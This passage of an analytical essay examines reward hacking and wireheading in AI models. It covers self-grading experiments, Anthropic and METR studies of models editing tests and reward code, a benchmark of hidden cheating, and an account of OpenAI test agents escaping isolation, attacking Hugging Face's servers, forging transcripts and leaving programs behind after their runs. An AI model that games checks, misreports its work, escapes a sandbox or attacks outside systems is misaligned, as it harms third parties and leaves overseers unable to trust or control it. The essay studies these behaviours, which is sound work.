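Turner answered that timing could determine which motive develops. If the robot comes to care about rubbish before it learns that anyone is training it, motives to do with reward may get too little reinforcement to grow. Demski doubted this, though without much confidence. He suspected that all the candidate motives are present in a large network from the start, so the order in which the robot learns things makes little difference. Turner then imagined an AI that cares about diamonds, discovers its training process and sets its own learning rate to zero, so that no later feedback could make it care about reward.

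Few AIs in training can switch off their own learning, so we can't conclude much from that example. But Demski's argument is also limited, because if two motives earn identical feedback, the feedback can neither create the bad one nor remove it. Training favours pursuing the signal only when tampering is possible and the model tries it. How likely that is depends on the training tasks and the model's existing dispositions.

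Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Back then he was picturing a robot that started out knowing nothing about reward, whereas a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that crave it, before reinforcement begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking. So far, he says, people have observed models finding unintended ways to complete tasks. Part of what would prove him wrong is a model that chose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.

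### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting created a situation in which tampering is always possible and takes no skill. Their proof shows why an ideal agent would do it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1, is the most that honest work can be expected to earn in a step. An agent that tampers at every step collects

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

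If it works honestly for one step and then does as well as it possibly can, it collects at most

$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first total exceeds the second by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is always positive. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, the totals are 10 and 9.8. The difference doesn't depend on the discount, so even an agent that cares only about the next step should tamper. Short-sighted agents ignored the delusion box because it took five unrewarded steps to reach, but tampering here is rewarded immediately.

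A model that grades itself meets these conditions. In each round, it produces an answer and a grade between 0 and 1. The grade is its reward, so a nonsense answer with a grade of 1 earns the maximum. But the proof describes the best possible policy, and Turner argues that training may not find it.

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised a news story in one sentence. An outside measure scored the answers. In the "Control" condition, the model only answered, and the outside score was its reward. In "Honest", it also graded itself, but the reward ignored the grade. In "Selfgrade", it got the same prompts as in "Honest", but its own grade was the reward. Any difference between the last two conditions must come from what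 set the reward.

On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in "Selfgrade" and 0.55 in "Honest". On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 in "Selfgrade" and close to zero or negative in "Honest". Arithmetic was similar, with substantial inflation only when the grade set the reward. "Control" had no self-assigned grade, and Llama's reward and accuracy on summaries both stayed around 0.20. In "Selfgrade", its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05.

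The 0.55 probably overstates how much the models overrated their own summaries to begin with. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary, and even a good summary usually scores far below 1. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is more reliable because the same strict scoring applies to both.

Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks in "Selfgrade", but Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat honest work and tampering as additive sources of reward. That doesn't fit their set-up, in which a correct answer earned no extra reward. More likely, Mistral could already do the arithmetic and training didn't damage that ability.

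The training algorithm shows how little the models had to understand. After each round, it compares the reward with a running average of recent rewards, without considering the quality of the summary. Suppose the average is 0.6. If the model gives itself 0.9, the algorithm makes everything the model wrote in that round more likely, including the bad summary. If the model gives itself 0.4, the algorithm makes that round's output less likely. Once the model always gives itself 1, the average rises to 1 and the model stops learning.

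Here reward trained a habit into the network, much as Turner describes. The prompts were the same in "Honest" and "Selfgrade", so a model couldn't have learned from them that its grade had become its reward. The models also never had to choose between reward and the task, since they could have written a good summary and still given it full marks. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Turner, but it makes his exception look less unusual, because a model that scores itself during training has access to the reward button in every round.

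The successful remedy was to stop using the grade to set the reward. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it might still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### From small cheats to tampering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested whether lesser forms of cheating lead to tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the first, it was rewarded for flattering users' political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then put the model in a new situation where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

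The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner sees this rarity as evidence for his view, with some justification, since the model could have edited the code in every trial. But cheating on the earlier tasks led the model to tamper occasionally, even though tampering itself was never rewarded.

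In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a much larger spillover. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they had it work on the code for their own research project, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

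Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated nearly always, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Training rewarded much the same acts with or without this instruction, so what the model learned from them depended on whether the instructions treated them as wrong.

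### Whether models recognise their own cheating

An agent that cheats without realising it has a different fault from one that knows it is cheating and continues. Earlier reinforcement learners mostly had the first fault. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, gives the example of a program that learned a boat-racing game with no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played.

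METR tested o3, a newer model from OpenAI, on programming and research tasks. On one task o3 cheated in every run, for instance by interfering with the scoring code or copying the answer that the scorer would check against. Across a larger, more varied set of tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

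Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR tried several wordings on one task, including a plain request to solve it in the intended way, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR concedes that this story was obviously contrived. People who took METR's tests for money almost never cheated in the ways the models did. METR knows of one who did, and of a few who cheated in ways unavailable to the models, such as starting the clock late.

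Since models can recognise cheating, developers could try having one model flag another's cheats and penalising those cheats in training. METR warns that this also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. This is a practical version of Demski's point, since the penalty depends on what the monitor reports rather than what the model did.

Other evidence suggests that models often miss their own exploits. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. They trained a language model to score well under the rules without asking it to look for loopholes. In the 32 realistic cases, its strategies exploited on average 61% of the gaps that real amendments had closed. When they asked the model to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes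 as exploitative. It was good at spotting loopholes with an obvious legal or ethical side but poor at spotting those that relied on vague procedures or on interactions between several institutions.

Calling the model blind to the other 63% would be a stretch. The strategies complied with the letter of the rules, and the prompt had told the model how it would score points, so there is a reasonable case that it had not exploited anything. Liu and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect. Models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked for a high score. A model may therefore have the concept of a loophole but apply it to its own work only when the prompt brings it up. That is close to poor monitoring, as Johnson and colleagues use the term for machines.

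The most detailed evidence on what models recognise comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), which takes its hypotheses from criminology. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. They told each model to follow the specification, not to alter the tests, and that the task would be accepted once every test passed. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty one.

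Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, and nearly always reported the contradiction. Five other models made 120 attempts each:

| Model | Cheated | Recognised the contradiction | Called its approach a hack or cheating | Explained it clearly to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 32 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 29 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 33 | 23 |
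| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 47 | 70 |

The last three columns count only the attempts in which the model cheated. Two AI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol itself, judged the reasoning and the reports, and a feature counted only if both found it. GPT-5.6 and Gemini show only a summary of their reasoning, so their figures for what they recognised may be too low.

In 97% of the cases of cheating, the model's reasoning recognised that the test and the specification conflicted. It called its own approach a hack or a cheat in only 34%, and a model can recognise the conflict without recognising that its way around it is wrong. Kimi usually broke the specification and then gave its reasons and a request for someone to correct the test, which many programmers would consider reasonable. Gemini never gave a clear explanation. Only 27 of the 467 cases involved editing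 the test file, and the rest were reward hacking that did not interfere with the reward channel.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Philosophers speak of weakness of will when someone judges that one course is better and freely takes another. A model can't be weak-willed about a loophole it hasn't noticed, but one that knowingly cheats might be, if it also judges that it would be better not to. When o3 answered "no", it was answering a question about the user's intentions, so its answer doesn't show that it made that judgment.

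An agent shows weakness of will only if it breaks a commitment, and the best candidate in these studies is GPT-5.6. Ozer and Nti first gave it 200 written dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work, and it never chose the shortcut. In half of the dilemmas, they told it to assume human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, and it gave moral reasons such as honesty for refusing in 88 of those 100 answers. It then cheated on 86% of the programming tasks.

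In a model, that gap may only mean that different kinds of training left different habits, though in a person it would suggest weakness or hypocrisy. MacDiarmid's model, which its developers had corrected only in conversation, behaved well in conversation but badly as an agent. METR likewise suspects that its tests are more like the settings where models learn to get high scores than those where they learn to follow people's wishes. If so, what GPT-5.6 writes about shortcuts hardly governs what it does when it programs.

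It is also unclear how far models have stable goals that they could betray. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a questionnaire offering choices between some money now and more later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the models' measured impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier set of answers. They think the models took the repeated question as a hint to answer differently. They use "functional self-control" to mean behaviour that matches the human trait, and do not claim that a model feels temptation.

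A better test would hold a model's understanding fixed and change something else. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came close in *Breaking Bad*. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating, and compared the average activity inside the network for the two kinds of story. They used the difference as a measure of how badly a task seemed to be going, and tracked it while Qwen3.6-27B worked on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The measure rose over the ten turns before the model cheated and fell sharply afterwards.

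They also added or subtracted this pattern of activity while the model worked. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, a moderate subtraction reduced the cheating rate to 39%. On another task, adding the pattern raised the rate from 41% to 87%. Within this range of adjustments, Qwen always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but the adjustments changed how long it kept trying honest fixes before it gave up and cheated.

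This is the nearest thing to weakness of will in a language model, since the same recognition goes with different conduct depending on an inner state that resembles discouragement. But the state is not a reliable sign of cheating. Most of Qwen's honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated, and in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the measure didn't separate cheating from honest failure. Qwen also recognised only that the tests were impossible, not that editing them was wrong. Its usual justification for the edit was that the test contained something like a typo.

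The treatment didn't make Qwen wise either. It would have been sensible to say that the task was impossible, but the treated model kept submitting fixes until it ran out of attempts. A stronger subtraction stopped the cheating altogether because the model could no longer tell that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

### Whether any judgement was involved

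Talk of judgement may be misplaced here. On a deflationary reading, training rewarded certain outputs and the models now produce them, without ever making a decision that could be wise or unwise. That seems right for the models that Africa and Ting trained. It also explains why o3 cheated in METR's tests even though it got no reward for its scores there. It must have picked up the cheating in training and carried it over. On one task, the models often assumed that answers were available and tried to read them, although METR had supplied none.

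The reading fits other results less well. Ozer and Nti repeated their programming tasks with added instructions to give the specification priority, leave the faulty test failing, and explain the conflict. They also told the models that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. With these instructions, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts. A notice that a human auditor would review every change reduced Kimi's cheating from 57 attempts in 60 to 26, though it had no effect on three of the other models that cheated. A reflex wouldn't respond so precisely to a change of instructions. MacDiarmid's experiment is also evidence against a reflex, because models learned different things from the same kind of reward depending on what the instructions said about cheating.

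Ozer and Nti's single instruction worked very well, but METR's hardly worked at all. This may be partly because METR mostly told o3 what not to do, while Ozer and Nti told their models what to do instead and assured them that it would count. Their models were also newer, and their tasks much smaller.

Behaviour learned through reward can still involve judgement, so the deflationary reading sets up a false choice between training and judgement. A pupil who began copying homework because it earned good marks can still decide each time whether to copy. For recent language models, training probably explains why cheating is such a ready option, and something that at least works like judgement affects whether they take it.

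The same results make weakness of will a less plausible explanation for most of the cheating that Ozer and Nti recorded. Telling a weak-willed person which of two rules comes first doesn't usually help, because he already knows what he ought to do. These models look more like employees who got contradictory orders, followed the one that seemed to decide whether their work passed, and often kept quiet about the conflict. In 159 of the 467 cases, the model identified the contradiction in its reasoning but either left it out of its report or misdescribed the program. This is a serious fault, but the fault is dishonesty towards the user rather than imprudence about the model's own ends.

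### The four questions applied to language models

None of these systems malfunctioned. The models that inflated their grades did what a standard learning algorithm makes a network do when the grade is the reward. The design of o3 and the later models includes a training process that rewarded high scores, and the models pursued them.

The models missed goals that belonged to the people who set the tasks. A model would be imprudent only if it failed a goal of its own, and there is little sign that these models had any, apart from GPT-5.6's refusals to take shortcuts that it then took. Even those refusals may show only how it has learned to talk about shortcuts.

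Nothing suggests that Africa and Ting's models could tell their grades apart from the quality they were meant to measure. The newer models often can, and a few words in the prompt may determine whether they use the distinction. Poor monitoring therefore fairly describes a model that misses a loophole it could have recognised if asked in the right way, but not one that writes in its reasoning that it is cheating and then tells the user that all the tests passed.

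More capable models don't consistently cheat more or less. METR's impression was that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, yet two of the strongest models that Ozer and Nti tested never cheated. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, fourteen models tried to exploit the tests in 38 of 2,912 attempts, and the model that did so most often ranked in the middle. Tampering with the grader never raised a score there, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Ability has a clearer effect on how much a model can access. Africa and Ting's models could change only a grade, o3 could change the scoring code, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test.

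## The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into it during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task instructs an agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in, using only one specified flaw. In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

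Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents discussed their tasks with one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had met on an improvised message board. The agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers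 that lasted from 11 to 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to search its datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

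Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026). They could calculate what a flag had to be without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

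As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Any of these agents could have passed on the first night by submitting the flag it had calculated.

The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These estimates of the main motive are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, and an agent might want old records either to understand the scorer or to find solutions.

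Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October 2026 Fortune article, gives a third version, in which the agents attacked to hide that they had cheated. This is true only in the sense that the agents wrote constantly about hiding their cheating from the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide anything from people.

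### Whether this was wireheading

Stealing an answer is reward hacking rather than wireheading, because the scorer still works correctly when it marks a stolen answer. Finding out how the scorer works doesn't alter the reward channel either. A student who breaks into the school office to read the marking scheme has behaved badly but hasn't changed any marks.

However, hundreds of the agents also tried to change their marks by replacing the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version, falsifying their transcripts, or tampering with the grading. Successfully tampering with the grading would have been wireheading as clearly as tying a step counter to a metronome is. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents hadn't found a general way past the scorer. Wijk and colleagues didn't establish what each agent finally submitted, so they can't rule out that some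 smaller trick worked.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had really run another. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. The agents believed that the transcripts were part of the reward channel, but no scorer was reading them, so even a perfect forgery couldn't have raised a score.

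It is also doubtful whether the score was a reward signal, because OpenAI was testing these agents, not training them, and the score probably had no effect on them. Like o3 in METR's earlier tests, they seem to have learned their habits in training. OpenAI found that one agent, told during training to recreate a hidden program, obtained the original and copied it, and was rewarded for it. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. The agents' conduct in July is therefore best described as reward hacking that included some failed attempts at wireheading.

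### The argument from disproportion

Several commentators thought the agents had shown terrible judgement. HeadTopics' *AI報酬ハッキングの深刻化とアライメント課題の根本的難題*, a Japanese summary of a WIRED article, argues that a person in the agents' place would have seen at once that a cyberattack lasting several days was out of proportion to a high test score. The security firm Hacktron wrote that a model able to solve unsolved mathematical problems still "lacks the basic judgment of a child". A reader could easily conclude from these criticisms that the agents were unwise.

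Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, instead told Fortune (2026) that the models had received a goal and pursued it in the cleverest way they could think of, without deviating from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They disagree about which goal counts. The instructions told agents that they would fail if they used anything but the specified flaw, so OpenAI is right about what it asked for. Ó hÉigeartaigh may still be right about the goal the models had learned to pursue, which was to pass.

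For an agent that wants only a pass, it isn't clear what the attack was out of proportion to. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the test was scored. According to Financiarul, they pointed out that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and a cheat has a probability $p$ of going undetected. Admitting defeat is worth 0 and cheating is worth $p$, so cheating is better however small $p$ is. If getting caught cost the agent $c$, cheating would be better only when

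$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

To be worth trying, cheating would need a better than even chance of success if the penalty equaled the value of a pass, and a chance above 90% if the penalty were nine times as large. Neither calculation includes the damage to Hugging Face, because nobody had put it in the score.

The charge of disproportion therefore needs evidence that the agents could give weight to anything besides the score, and the transcripts contain some. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, although HeadTopics claims that AI systems can't see how unnatural such an attack is. One agent refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials.

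Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. A similar situation came up when one agent thought of emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and asked for consent on the message board. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agents had some sense of limits, but both were hacking at the time they rejected the email.

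Most of the agents that had doubts about the attack went ahead anyway. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but also that the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it", so it should continue. This reasoning is better evidence of poor judgement than the size of the attack, because the agents raised the right consideration themselves and then applied it badly.

Other agents' example does seem to have mattered. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Newsroom America (2026) reported in November on a preprint from researchers affiliated with Harvard, in which 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. If that result holds up, imitation is a likely reason so many agents joined the attack. The message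 board figures alone can't show this, because most of the agents there had come looking for a way to cheat.

### A bad plan even for a cheat

The attack was also a poor way to get a pass. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how it would help and only hoped to find something interesting. The whole effort was based on a check that didn't exist. This mistake was hard to discover because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and never saw its mark. Some agents tried to get round this by leaving behind programs to report on the scorer after they stopped.

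Such experiments could ruin an agent's own chance of passing, but many agents volunteered for them. One that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after the others urged it on, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". These agents weren't simply pursuing the highest score for themselves, unlike Ring and Orseau's reward seeker, which would never give up its own reward so that strangers could collect theirs.

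The obvious alternative was to report that the task was impossible. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to the hacking or cheating, and none did. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious, but an agent can be careful at each step without ever asking whether it should take the next one.

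### How able is a model that cheats?

If a model cheats often enough, its testers can't tell how capable it is. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the break-in. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

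METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6, for example, extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
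|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR relied on other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.6 wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

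The choice between the first and last rows depends partly on what ability means. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the reward an agent collects, so they would have no reason to lower a model's score for cheating, but someone who wants to know whether the model can write software would. This makes it harder to tell whether more capable models cheat more, since a model can look more capable by cheating without getting caught.

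### Whether "unwise" treats a program as a person

In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. "Unwise" might seem anthropomorphic too, since wisdom is usually a quality of people.

But "rogue" suggests that the agents had a loyalty and abandoned it, which "unwise" needn't suggest. When people say that a bank made an unwise loan or a chess computer made an unwise capture, they mean that the action was a bad one given what was at stake, and they ascribe no inner life to the bank or the computer. Wijk and colleagues use "poor judgment" in much this way to describe the AI agents that helped them analyse the transcripts, because those agents made errors that a reasonable human researcher would have avoided. Their statements about what the agents in the attack wanted or believed can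 also be read as summaries of what those agents wrote and did.

In this sense, calling the break-in "unwise" means only that it was a bad thing to do, by a standard that may belong to Hugging Face or the public. It doesn't show that any of the agents was imprudent.

The word also applies to the people involved. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents on the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. About three weeks later, on 19 July, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the break-in. It accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

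The economist Daron Acemoglu mostly blames the developers. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he argues that the problem is how companies train their models, not that the models are too advanced. Relentless training on narrow measures such as benchmark scores and user approval, he says, produces a "distorted intelligence" that cheats and flatters. OpenAI's findings about its training runs support him. His remedy, simpler measures for more specialised models, looks less promising here. ExploitGym's measure was already about as simple and specialised as possible, since it depended only on whether the agent had the right flag.

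Instructions may do more. OpenAI later reran the test with the software and standing instructions it uses for its products, including instructions to stay within bounds. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Ozer and Nti found something similar when they told models to report a faulty test. The drop suggests that the models were capable of better judgement than the agents showed in July.

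### The four questions applied to the agents

Training had rewarded persistence and some kinds of cheating, so the agents weren't malfunctioning when they persisted and cheated. The test was faulty because it included tasks with no honest solution.

The agents harmed Hugging Face and did not show OpenAI what it wanted to know, which was whether its models could exploit particular flaws. It is harder to say whether they also acted against their own interests. Most of the important agents stopped running early on 12 July, apparently because something outside the test shut them down, so nobody knows whether their plan would have earned them a pass. An agent that gave up its own chance of passing may have been imprudent, or it may have cared about the other agents.

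Another model, GLM-5.3, has shown something closer to prudence about its own future. The blogger thezvi, in *Misaligned!*, quotes a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In one or two of every thousand test runs, the model reasoned that a bad action during training might make it more likely to act badly later, and considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. Gandhi refused the pill for the same reason. Apollo Research finds the model's reasoning worrying because a model could use the same foresight to protect bad goals from correction.

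The agents that broke into Hugging Face could certainly tell passing honestly from appearing to pass, since they spent days working on the latter. Their monitoring failed when they relied so heavily on an untested belief about the scorer, and when they noticed that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway.

Greater ability made the break-in possible, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, a more able model would be safer on tasks it can solve but more dangerous on impossible ones. If the agents had known more about the scorer, they probably wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face. They would still have cheated by handing in the flags they had calculated on the first night, and OpenAI might have mistaken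 the results for skill.
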